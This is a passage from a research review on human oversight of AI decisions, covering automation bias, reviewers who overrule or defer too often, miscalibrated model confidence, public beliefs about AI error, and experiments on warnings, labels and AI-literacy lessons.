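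A reviewer's suspicions also become less reliable as the AI makes fewer errors. Suppose a reviewer suspects 60% of an AI's errors and, mistakenly, 3% of its correct outputs. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 outputs produce 60 justified suspicions and 27 false ones, so the reviewer's suspicions are right about 69% of the time. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, 1,000 outputs produce 6 justified suspicions and about 30 false ones, so they are right only about 17% of the time. A reviewer who learns from this will start to dismiss their own doubts, including the justified ones.

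Many real review jobs involve long runs of normal cases. Radiologists in breast cancer screening interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no signs of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a study of Germany's screening programme. But in the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. Radiologists could do even worse with an AI that rarely makes errors, although the experiment didn't test this.

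### Reviewers who overrule too often

Reviewers can also trust an AI too little. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid American adults to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, but the AI, OpenAI's GPT-4o, could not. It estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of statements given a 70% estimate were true. They compared several ways of dividing the work between the participants and the AI.

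| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when fairly sure, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when fairly sure, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

The AI improved people's decisions, but people who had the final say on every statement did no better than the AI alone. Results were best when people decided only the statements the AI was unsure about. When the AI's estimate was 50%, people got 62% right. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

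Agarwal and colleagues found that people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was 50%, as automation bias would predict. But this reduced effort did little harm. People lost more accuracy because they overestimated the quality of their own information and so overruled good estimates. Correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's underuse of the AI's information would add only 0.1.

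In an August 2026 update, the researchers estimated how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model with access to the web. The model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. If people made every decision with its help, they would be right only 83.0% of the time. The best division of work between people and the model would reach 86.7%, with people deciding about 14% of the statements. The figures for people are predictions that assume they would respond to the new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. If the predictions are right, requiring a person to make every decision would lower accuracy by about three percentage points compared with using the model alone.

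If people review only the cases where the AI is uncertain, nobody reviews its confident mistakes. Even a well-calibrated AI is wrong one time in 20 when it is 95% sure. This arrangement also requires reliable estimates of the AI's uncertainty, which the researchers could produce only because they already knew which statements were true. An agency that can't check a large sample of past decisions would not know which cases to send to a person.

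In another experiment, professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*). Seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average, but having information that the AI lacked did.

These radiologists trusted the AI too little, whereas those in the mammogram experiment trusted it too much. One likely reason for the difference is that the mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions from the AI. Both groups had trouble telling when the AI was wrong.

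### The case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Some leave the final decision to an official's discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight that any of these three approaches requires.

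A person's token approval is enough to get around a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion to overrule a system often use it badly. Police officers in London judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, too often overruled recommendations to release people before trial, which came from programs that estimate a defendant's risk. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

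Policies that require meaningful human involvement don't define it precisely, but reviewers are generally expected to understand the algorithm, feel free to disagree with it and weigh all the other evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust wrong recommendations more. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. He also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff and then asking the same staff to find its mistakes.

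Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a faulty system seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. It still allowed judges to consult the program in sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. In Green's view, the court should have asked whether the program was good enough to use at all.

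Human oversight can also shift blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to use such an unreliable system.

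Later experiments with teachers and fact-checkers support Green's argument about reviewers' abilities. His argument about legitimacy is harder to test, because researchers would need to know whether agencies and courts would have rejected these systems without a promise of human review. The Wisconsin and Detroit cases show that such a promise can help keep a faulty system in use, but not how often it does. In Michigan, the human review requirement did not have this effect, because the agency had already stopped its automatic fraud findings when legislators imposed it.

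Green would require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The public would then have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. These requirements could satisfy people who worry about errors, but a poll about human review alone would not show that.

### What reviewers need

Defenders of oversight accept much of this criticism but argue that review can work if organisations design it well. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. They say an effective overseer must be able to recognise when something is wrong and have the power to change the outcome, which requires suitable expertise, training, enough time and clearly assigned duties.

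Access to independent information may matter most for catching AI errors. A reviewer who can telephone the applicant or examine the patient may learn something that was not in the AI's input. Without such information, the reviewer has to be better than the AI at the same task. This would explain why extra information helped the radiologists when AI predictions did not. Legal citations suit human review so well partly because reviewers can check them against independent sources.

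The order of work also matters, because reviewers who record their own judgment before they see the AI's have something to compare it with. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, calls this one promising. But reviewers must then do the whole task themselves, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Organisations under pressure to handle many cases are unlikely to review each one carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approving every decision as the strongest but slowest form of control, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping as volume grows. Cigna's doctors, who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, are an extreme example. The book recommends individual approval for decisions that are high-value or affect vulnerable people, and lighter monitoring for the rest.

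Reviewers who check one case at a time also miss systematic errors, which show up only across many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore propose several levels of oversight. One person might correct individual outputs as they appear, another would look for patterns across weeks of decisions, and a third would enforce legal obligations.

There is less evidence that review works in everyday practice than in experiments. The clearest success among Green's examples comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff use an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. The county trains its staff and requires written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but the evaluation doesn't show which of these measures, if any, helped.

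An agency could test its own reviewers by inserting known errors among ordinary cases, then counting how many errors they correct and how many correct outputs they wrongly reverse. The agency needs both figures to work out whether review reduces errors overall. Spatola similarly recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after using a system for a long time. None of the oversight laws described earlier sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

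### Review for appeals and accountability

Another reply to Green is that review can be worthwhile even if it catches few errors, because it gives people someone who will listen and answer for the decision. Many of the Greek teachers cared about this. Three-quarters of their comments expressing reservations about AI grading raised ethical concerns, chiefly that AI can't take account of individual circumstances. One teacher asked whether it could recognise that a student had been ill.

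Appeals may also catch errors better than routine review. People are more likely to appeal when they have good reason to think a decision is wrong, so errors should be more common among appeals than among decisions in general, and a reviewer who suspects an error is more likely to be right. The person appealing can also supply facts that the system never had. Green objects that many people lack the knowledge or money to appeal, and that appeals come after the harm has begun. Someone who loses a benefit may go without it for months before winning.

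A reviewer in name only can't serve these purposes either. In-Mind points out that patients may assume a doctor can explain an AI's diagnosis even when the doctor understands it no better than they do. Patients also have little reason to try to persuade a doctor who has no authority to change the diagnosis.

### What the public thinks reviewers do

Hearing that a human is involved can make people think an AI is more accurate. In *Ties of Trust* (2025), people judged the accuracy of a language model tool that analyses political speech. Trust in the tool rose significantly when humans were involved, and slightly more for humans in general than for experts. But hearing that the people who checked the output were data journalists did not raise ratings of its accuracy. One participant doubted that people could be fully objective about politics.

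In-Mind compares a purely symbolic human role to the picture of a credit card that appears when someone pays with a phone. The picture makes the process feel familiar without changing how it works. Patients or applicants may therefore trust a system more than it deserves and challenge fewer of its mistakes. However, these studies measure trust and reviewers' performance separately. Researchers would need to measure both in the same system to show that oversight reassures people without reducing errors.

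For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed people in six countries about AI in journalism and other fields. Only 33% believed that journalists always or often check AI output before publishing it, according to MediaPost. The share was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who distrust it.

Beliefs about reviewers seem to depend partly on trust in the institution that employs them. A participant who reads about an imaginary official with the final say may picture someone careful, but may doubt that a real newsroom or benefits office checks AI output. That participant could still support a human oversight requirement, because they think organisations won't do the checks unless the law makes them.

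## Why an accurate picture of AI error is hard to form

Human review is most useful for decisions that an AI is likely to get wrong. To judge where to use review, people need a rough idea of how often AI systems make mistakes and in which kinds of decisions. Several obstacles make this hard to learn. Some lead people to trust AI too much, others too little, and a few can have either effect.

### Confident wording

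People routinely treat fluency and confidence as signs that a speaker is credible (*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Language models often write fluently and confidently even when they are wrong, so a reader who relies on these signs gets little warning of the error.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from a model's responses whether its answers are right. They measured the model's internal confidence using the probabilities it assigned to each possible answer, which users don't normally see. They then showed 122 people the model's answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions, with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

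A useful measure of confidence should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The table shows how often the right answer had the higher confidence when paired with a wrong one. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

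The probabilities contained a fair amount of information about which answers were wrong, but the text conveyed little of it to readers. Readers of the multiple-choice answers also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low. As a result, the models got only 50% to 63% right, and anyone who expected their usual performance would have guessed too high.

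In a second experiment with 179 people, longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling which were right. Readers became more doubtful when an explanation began with words such as "I am not sure".

Users can also ask a chatbot how sure it is, but the answer is an unreliable guide. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models gave an average confidence of 88% but were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard tasks. Asked to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models gave an average confidence of 34%, although their guesses had less than a 10% chance of being right. On easy tests they were right more often than their stated confidence implied, so a user who takes the figure literally will trust the model too much on hard questions and too little on easy ones.

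Those 11 models are now old, but newer ones still have the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Two models did better than the human tester. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a narrower test of six leading models. For five of them, stated confidence did not usefully indicate whether an answer was right, though some models were consistently more confident than others.

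### Judging an AI as if it were a person

When an AI does a hard task well, people tend to expect it to do easier ones well too, as a person usually would. This expectation is often wrong because AI's abilities are uneven.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two imaginary models. Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus, so it is at least as good as A on every question. After trying A, a user correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, asks it 90 arithmetic questions and gets 90 right answers. After trying B, the user concludes that it can do any maths and asks it 30 questions of each of the three kinds. B gets the 30 single-variable calculus questions wrong and the other 60 right. The better model makes more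 mistakes in use because its abilities don't follow the pattern the user expects.

To find out what patterns people expect, the researchers collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise. Participants estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. When they did, they sometimes revised it in the wrong direction. For example, Llama-2, a model from Meta, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a line of basic arithmetic. It also correctly tracked three football players as they swapped positions, then failed a nearly identical problem. In both cases, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

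The researchers also estimated how well such expectations would match eight real models. GPT-4, the most capable, matched best when a wrong answer mattered no more than a missed opportunity. It matched worst when mistakes were so serious that a user would want to be 99% sure before relying on the model. The differences in that case were small (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best match, on a scale from 0 to 1), and the models are several generations old. But the result suggests that an impressive model can lead people to use it for things it can't do, a risk that could remain as AI improves.

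Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people expect AI to fail at the same tasks as humans. ChatGPT solved 82% of the 414 maths problems they gave it, compared with 67% for people. It was no more likely to solve the problems people found easy than the ones they found hard, but participants expected it to do worse on the hard ones. When they learned that it had got an easy problem wrong, they lost more confidence in it than when it had got a hard one wrong.

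In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose between a human and an AI for two kinds of maths problem and saw whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would produce an average of 14.4 right answers on ten problems of each kind, compared with 13.2 from using the AI for everything. Yet after 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything if it had a name and appeared to type its answers, while 15% did so if the researchers had presented it as a "black box".

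The same habit can make people trust an AI too little. Dreyfuss and Raux also showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The mistaken answers were all equally useless, but some were stranger than others. When asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install one or, more strangely, recommend baby food. After seeing the stranger mistakes, 39% of parents chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Most of Dewey's answers were very useful. A person who recommended baby food when asked about car seats would probably be a poor adviser, but the same mistake is weaker evidence that a chatbot is one.

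Not every experiment has found this effect. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool for a chance to earn 50 cents. They offered an average of 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The diagrams appeared in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to see. People may tolerate odd errors if they can tell when to expect them, but chatbot users rarely see the pattern so clearly.

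Participants in that experiment also reacted mildly to the number of errors. Their average offer fell from 27 cents after one error in ten to 21 cents after five. If only the tool's record mattered, a chance at 50 cents would be worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves and may have doubted their ability to do it. Still, they seem to have undervalued a good record and lowered their offers too little when the record was poor.

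*How do people think AI works?* (2026) reanalyses a survey of 2,301 US adults from August 2025, in which 45% thought that a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database and only 28% knew that it predicts which words should come next. Regular users did no better, at 44% and 27%. People who think a chatbot looks up its answers would expect it to give no answer when the database has none, so they have little reason to suspect that a detailed reply is invented. The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system that predicts words can't understand anything. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that this view overlooks abilities such as reasoning in several steps, which current models have within limited areas.

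### Errors that users can't check

People learn about an AI's errors mainly from the ones they recognise, so what they learn depends on what they already know. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw the AI's answer to each question and then gave their own. Most had no expertise in the subjects, and they gave the same answer as the AI 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of those questions, so they would have done slightly better by keeping its answer.

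People notice more of an AI's errors in subjects they know well, which can mislead them about what it is good at. Suppose a system gets 10% of both legal and medical questions wrong, and a lawyer who uses it notices 80% of the legal errors but only 10% of the medical ones. To the lawyer, it seems to be wrong 8% of the time about law and 1% of the time about medicine. The lawyer may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it is much better at medicine than at law, and a doctor would conclude the reverse. People also have more reason to ask about subjects they don't know, so many of their questions are ones where they are least able to spot a mistake, and the result is mostly too much trust.

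User reports can be a poor measure of how often AI is wrong. For example, Gallup found that 11% of Americans who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days said it had given them advice they believed was unsafe. That figure leaves out unsafe advice that users didn't recognise as unsafe, and may include sound advice that they mistrusted.

### Good averages and unreliable cases

Even someone who knew an AI's exact error rate could misjudge when it would be wrong. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that are highly competent on some requests and often wrong on others. Small changes in a request's wording, length or format can move it from one group to the other. Such a system may be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because users can't tell which kind of request they are making.

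A system might answer 99% of common questions correctly but only 59% of unusual ones. If one question in ten is unusual, the system is right 95% of the time overall. A user who expects a 5% error rate is right about the average, but trusts the common answers too little (1% are wrong) and the unusual ones far too much (41% are wrong). A survey that compared people's estimates with the system's overall score would record this user as perfectly calibrated.

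The same figures explain why two honest users can disagree about how often AI is wrong. Someone who asks only common questions will see one error in 100 answers, while someone with an unusual tax problem or a rare disease may see 40. *Humanity's First Exam* found a related gap between models' scores on a single try and their scores when every try had to be right.

### Beliefs about older systems

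AI systems change faster than most people's experience of them. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, GPT-4o misjudged 27% of statements, while a newer model with access to the web misjudged 14%. Someone who last tested a chatbot before such an improvement would expect about twice as many errors as it now makes. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% of US adults didn't use chatbots in February 2026, so about half the public had no recent experience to correct an old impression.

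Distrust can also last longer than unjustified trust, because a person who gives up on an AI after a bad answer won't see it improve, while a person who trusts it too much keeps using it and may eventually come across a mistake. Failures also seem to influence people more than successes. Vafa and colleagues estimated that people would change their expectations about another question 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

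Driverless cars allow one of the clearest comparisons between what people believe about AI and how it performs, because researchers can compare crash rates directly. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation, studied Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that they had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, the rates from 2021 to 2024 were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. At those rates, Waymo's cars would have about 64 crashes and human drivers about 203 over the roughly 50 million miles mentioned in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

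In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 71% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable riding in a driverless car, and only 5% had done so. Of those who had, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding in one may reassure people, or people who are already comfortable may be more likely to try it.

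People may be uncomfortable with driverless cars for reasons other than safety. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that, in a study of 4,631 US adults, willingness to ride was also linked to fears about jobs and inequality. When a poll for the advocacy group SAVE-US asked about safety itself, 36% of respondents in Austin, 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston considered autonomous vehicles safe, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Poll*.

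Beliefs about AI's performance are slowly becoming more accurate. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that most people who stopped thinking AI drives worse than humans came to think it drives only about as well. Americans who thought AI drives worse than people still outnumbered those who thought it drives better, as they did in 2023.

People don't underestimate AI at everything, though. In a YouGov survey quoted in Opinion Today's *Opinion Weekend* (2026), 44% of Americans said AI was better than humans at answering factual questions, and 18% said it was worse. Outdated beliefs can also be too optimistic. Someone who has learned that a chatbot gives sensible warnings when it is unsure may keep relying on those warnings after an update, although newer models are not always better calibrated.

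Researchers also find it hard to form an accurate picture of AI error, because models change quickly. The experiments on readers' confidence relied on models that few people still use, and by the time a careful study reaches the public, the systems it tested may have several successors. A study's error rates go out of date sooner than its findings about how people read and generalise.

### One word for many systems

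"AI" covers chatbots, scoring programs, image generators and self-driving cars, whose errors have little in common. When Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, about three in ten named chatbots, 8% named robots or science fiction, and 7% named images and videos. Programs that score loan applications or screen CVs were not among the common answers, although oversight laws mostly cover systems like these.

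The real danger with software that decides benefits claims is that it wrongly refuses the same kind of applicant every time, but a person who has only chatbots in mind may expect it to invent facts. Judging other systems by chatbots can lead people to trust them too much or too little, though the studies of algorithmic transference suggest that learning of one system's failures, at least, readily lowers trust in others.

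Even a narrower term such as "self-driving cars" can be too broad. SAVE-US says Tesla's driverless taxi service had at least 14 reported crashes in 800,000 miles, or 17.5 per million. That is many times Waymo's rate, although the two figures may count different kinds of crash. The institute's study, *Rise of the machines*, stresses that its results apply only to the driverless vehicles it examined. If the two companies' records really differ this much, no single belief about whether self-driving cars are safe could be accurate for both.

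Labeling a system as AI can also affect how people judge it. *AI Eyes on the Road* (2025) found that Europeans and Americans rated AI traffic surveillance as less capable, riskier and less transparent than conventional surveillance. Chinese participants did not rate the AI version as significantly more capable.

People also use AI without knowing it. *New sources of inaccuracy?* cites a survey in which 99% of Americans had used a product with AI features, but only 64% realised that they had. People who don't know that a product uses AI can't take its successes or failures into account when they judge AI.

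### News coverage and company messages

Journalists report what is unusual, so they don't cover a chatbot's routine correct answers. The number of errors they could report can also grow even as a system becomes more reliable. If a chatbot gives a million answers in its first year and 5% are wrong, it makes 50,000 errors. If it gives 20 million the next year and 1% are wrong, it makes 200,000 errors, four times as many, even though its error rate has fallen by four-fifths.

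Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety offices, made a similar complaint about driverless cars. According to Smart Cities Dive, he said people should judge them by data from millions of miles, not by overreacting to "a single viral video". However, a single failure can deserve wide coverage if it reveals a fault that affects thousands of people, as in the Michigan unemployment scandal. Researchers would have to compare a large sample of stories with test results for the same systems to establish how far news coverage distorts the overall picture.

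Coverage of AI's successes can mislead people as well. Difficult successes and absurd failures both make good stories, and people also infer the most about a person's ability from such events. Readers who judge AI by human standards may conclude from a mathematical breakthrough that a system can be trusted with simple sums, or from a miscounted row of mugs that it can't do mathematics. Even accurate news can therefore lead some readers to trust AI too much and others to trust it too little.

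AI companies have reason to promote their products to attract customers, but also to warn people about them, because a company may be held responsible for its product's mistakes. Air Canada, for example, faced legal consequences after its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. As Michael and colleagues note, OpenAI has advertised large reductions in hallucination while also telling users, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info". Both messages can be true, but users can't learn from either how often the system errs or on what kinds of task.

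Companies also decide how human their products seem. In the experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, a name and typing effect like those of real chatbots made people more likely to use the AI for tasks that humans did better. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that describing models as companions changes which mental abilities people think the models have. Making a chatbot more likeable may therefore also make its errors harder to predict.

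Shao notes that the effect of small disclaimers on public trust is unknown. A notice that appears beside every answer probably has little effect, because it can't help users tell right answers from wrong ones. It can only remind them that AI is fallible, and three-quarters of the adults in the Wisconsin survey already agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong.

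## Warnings, teaching and public deliberation about AI error

A reminder that AI makes mistakes may prompt people to check its answers, though it doesn't show which ones are wrong. Researchers have tested such reminders, as well as labels on AI-written text and lessons about how AI works. In other projects, organizers have asked panels of citizens to study AI and recommend rules for it.

Warnings, teaching and public deliberation might each help people tell reliable AI output from unreliable output, or might only raise or lower their trust in all of it. A good test therefore counts both how many wrong answers people reject and how many right answers they reject.

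### Warnings before a task

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. A sample was positive if most of its cells were a particular colour, so anyone could classify it by looking carefully. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of the first 60 samples. It was wrong on 10, always on samples with the two colours split 60 to 40. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

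The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read about AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 14% |
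| 2 | No warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| 3 (243 adults) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | The same warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students who read about the AI's errors made fewer than half as many mistakes as those who read nothing about accuracy. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error works better than stating accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups could be due to chance. What students read accounted for about 4% of the variation in their errors (partial eta squared of 0.043), a modest effect.

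The general warning in the second experiment had an effect of about the same size (0.039). On the mirror-image samples, where the AI was right, warned and unwarned participants both made errors about 6% of the time, so the warning helped people reject bad advice without making them more likely to reject good advice. But participants could check every recommendation against the picture, while someone who has only a chatbot's answer on an unfamiliar subject has nothing to check it against.

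The third experiment repeated the second and added a group without AI. This time the warning made no clear difference while the AI was on. People with AI support made far more errors on these samples than people without it, whether or not they had read the warning. The AI helped with the mirror-image samples, where errors fell from 13% without AI to between 3% and 5% with it. Over all 60 samples, though, the error rate was about 3% without AI and about 6% with it.

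After the AI was turned off, unwarned participants kept repeating its mistake. Warned participants did so less often, and their error rate was not significantly different from that of people who had never seen the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning protected participants, but the evidence is weak because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly either.

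Participants' estimates of the AI's error rate had little to do with how often they followed its wrong advice. In the first experiment, students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the closest estimate, averaging 22% when the true rate was 17%, but they also followed wrong advice most often.

These results are relevant to Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which expects overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness seems to offer some protection, but not reliably, even when the correct answer is clearly visible.

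Stronger warnings may not help. In experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Urging them to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, an article from TRR 318, the German research centre where the two work.

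### Labels on AI-written news

Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have proposed or adopted rules that require labels on AI-generated content. A label gives less information than a warning because it identifies who or what wrote a text but doesn't address mistakes.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a mid-2024 experiment on 3,861 British adults drawn from a random sample of addresses. Participants read a news article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence saying that ChatGPT had generated it.

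The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and slightly reduced interest in learning more about basic income. It did not change support for basic income or general concern about misinformation in online news, which differed by only 0.01 points between the groups.

Reading about AI beforehand seemed to soften the reaction. Half of the participants had first read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in journalism. The published estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points among these participants and 0.24 points among the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanation made AI-written news seem more normal.

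The labelled and unlabelled articles had the same text, so people who rated the labelled ones as less accurate were reacting to the source. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people were sceptical of headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Labels like these make people less trusting without helping them find errors. They could make things worse if readers assume an unlabelled article is accurate.

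A newsroom can still use labels for other purposes, such as being honest about how it works. The experiment did not measure whether people think a human should check AI-written news, so it can't show whether labels affect support for oversight.

### Knowledge of AI and willingness to use it

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies in which people who knew less about AI generally wanted to use it more. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose the more knowledgeable ones.

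In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI, then rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (submitting its text unchanged). Each additional right answer on the test was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten more right answers. A comparison of 27 countries found the same pattern, even after accounting for income, education and life expectancy.

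In a survey of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI did not think it made fewer mistakes. They rated it as less capable and feared its effects on humanity more, yet were more interested in using it. Tully and colleagues attribute this to awe. A program that writes a love poem can seem magical to someone who doesn't know how a language model works. Willingness to use AI is therefore a poor guide to how capable people think it is.

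The pattern also depended on the task. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer an AI or a human for various tasks. Less knowledgeable people were more willing to choose AI for tasks that seem to require human qualities, such as humour or emotion, while more knowledgeable people were more willing to choose it for other tasks. More knowledgeable people were thus more selective about using AI, although the researchers did not test whether people chose it for the tasks it does reliably.

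These studies measured knowledge but did not teach it, so they can't show that lessons would change anyone's behaviour. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) makes the stronger claim that literacy recalibrates people's reliance on AI, and cites research in which people with more AI literacy trusted medical AI less. But lower trust is better calibrated only if trust was too high before. The studies of algorithmic transference also give reason for caution, since participants who knew more about AI generalised from one system's failure as readily as everyone else.

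### Lessons about how AI works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested teaching in a small experiment that counted both kinds of mistake. They randomly divided 36 Estonian students in their last year of school into two groups. One group read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it well, with examples of hallucinations. The other read only a short introduction to ChatGPT. Everyone then solved eight maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

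| | Read the full text | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong recommendations | 51% | 44% |
| Rejected right recommendations | 37% | 19% |

The small rise in rejected wrong answers could be due to chance, but the larger rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant. Since half of the recommendations were right, students who had read the full text chose correctly whether to follow ChatGPT 57% of the time, compared with 62.5% for the others. The lesson seems to have made them more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at spotting its errors.

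With only 36 students, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite one study in which five minutes of reading reduced both kinds of mistake, and another in which people relied less on wrong advice after reading that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data. Telling people when an AI fails may be more useful than describing its limits in general, because it gives them a reason to doubt some outputs more than others.

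Lessons can also improve knowledge without affecting trust. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), some of the 274 participants in an experiment played the role of a language model in training. They reported higher AI literacy afterwards than the control group. Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but the control group's trust also fell, from 4.91 to 4.54, perhaps because both groups had heard about AI's limitations.

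Practice may work better than reading. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, of whom 76 had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained why fluent answers can be wrong. Pupils also practised predicting whether a chatbot would answer a question well, judging the answer, and asking again if necessary.

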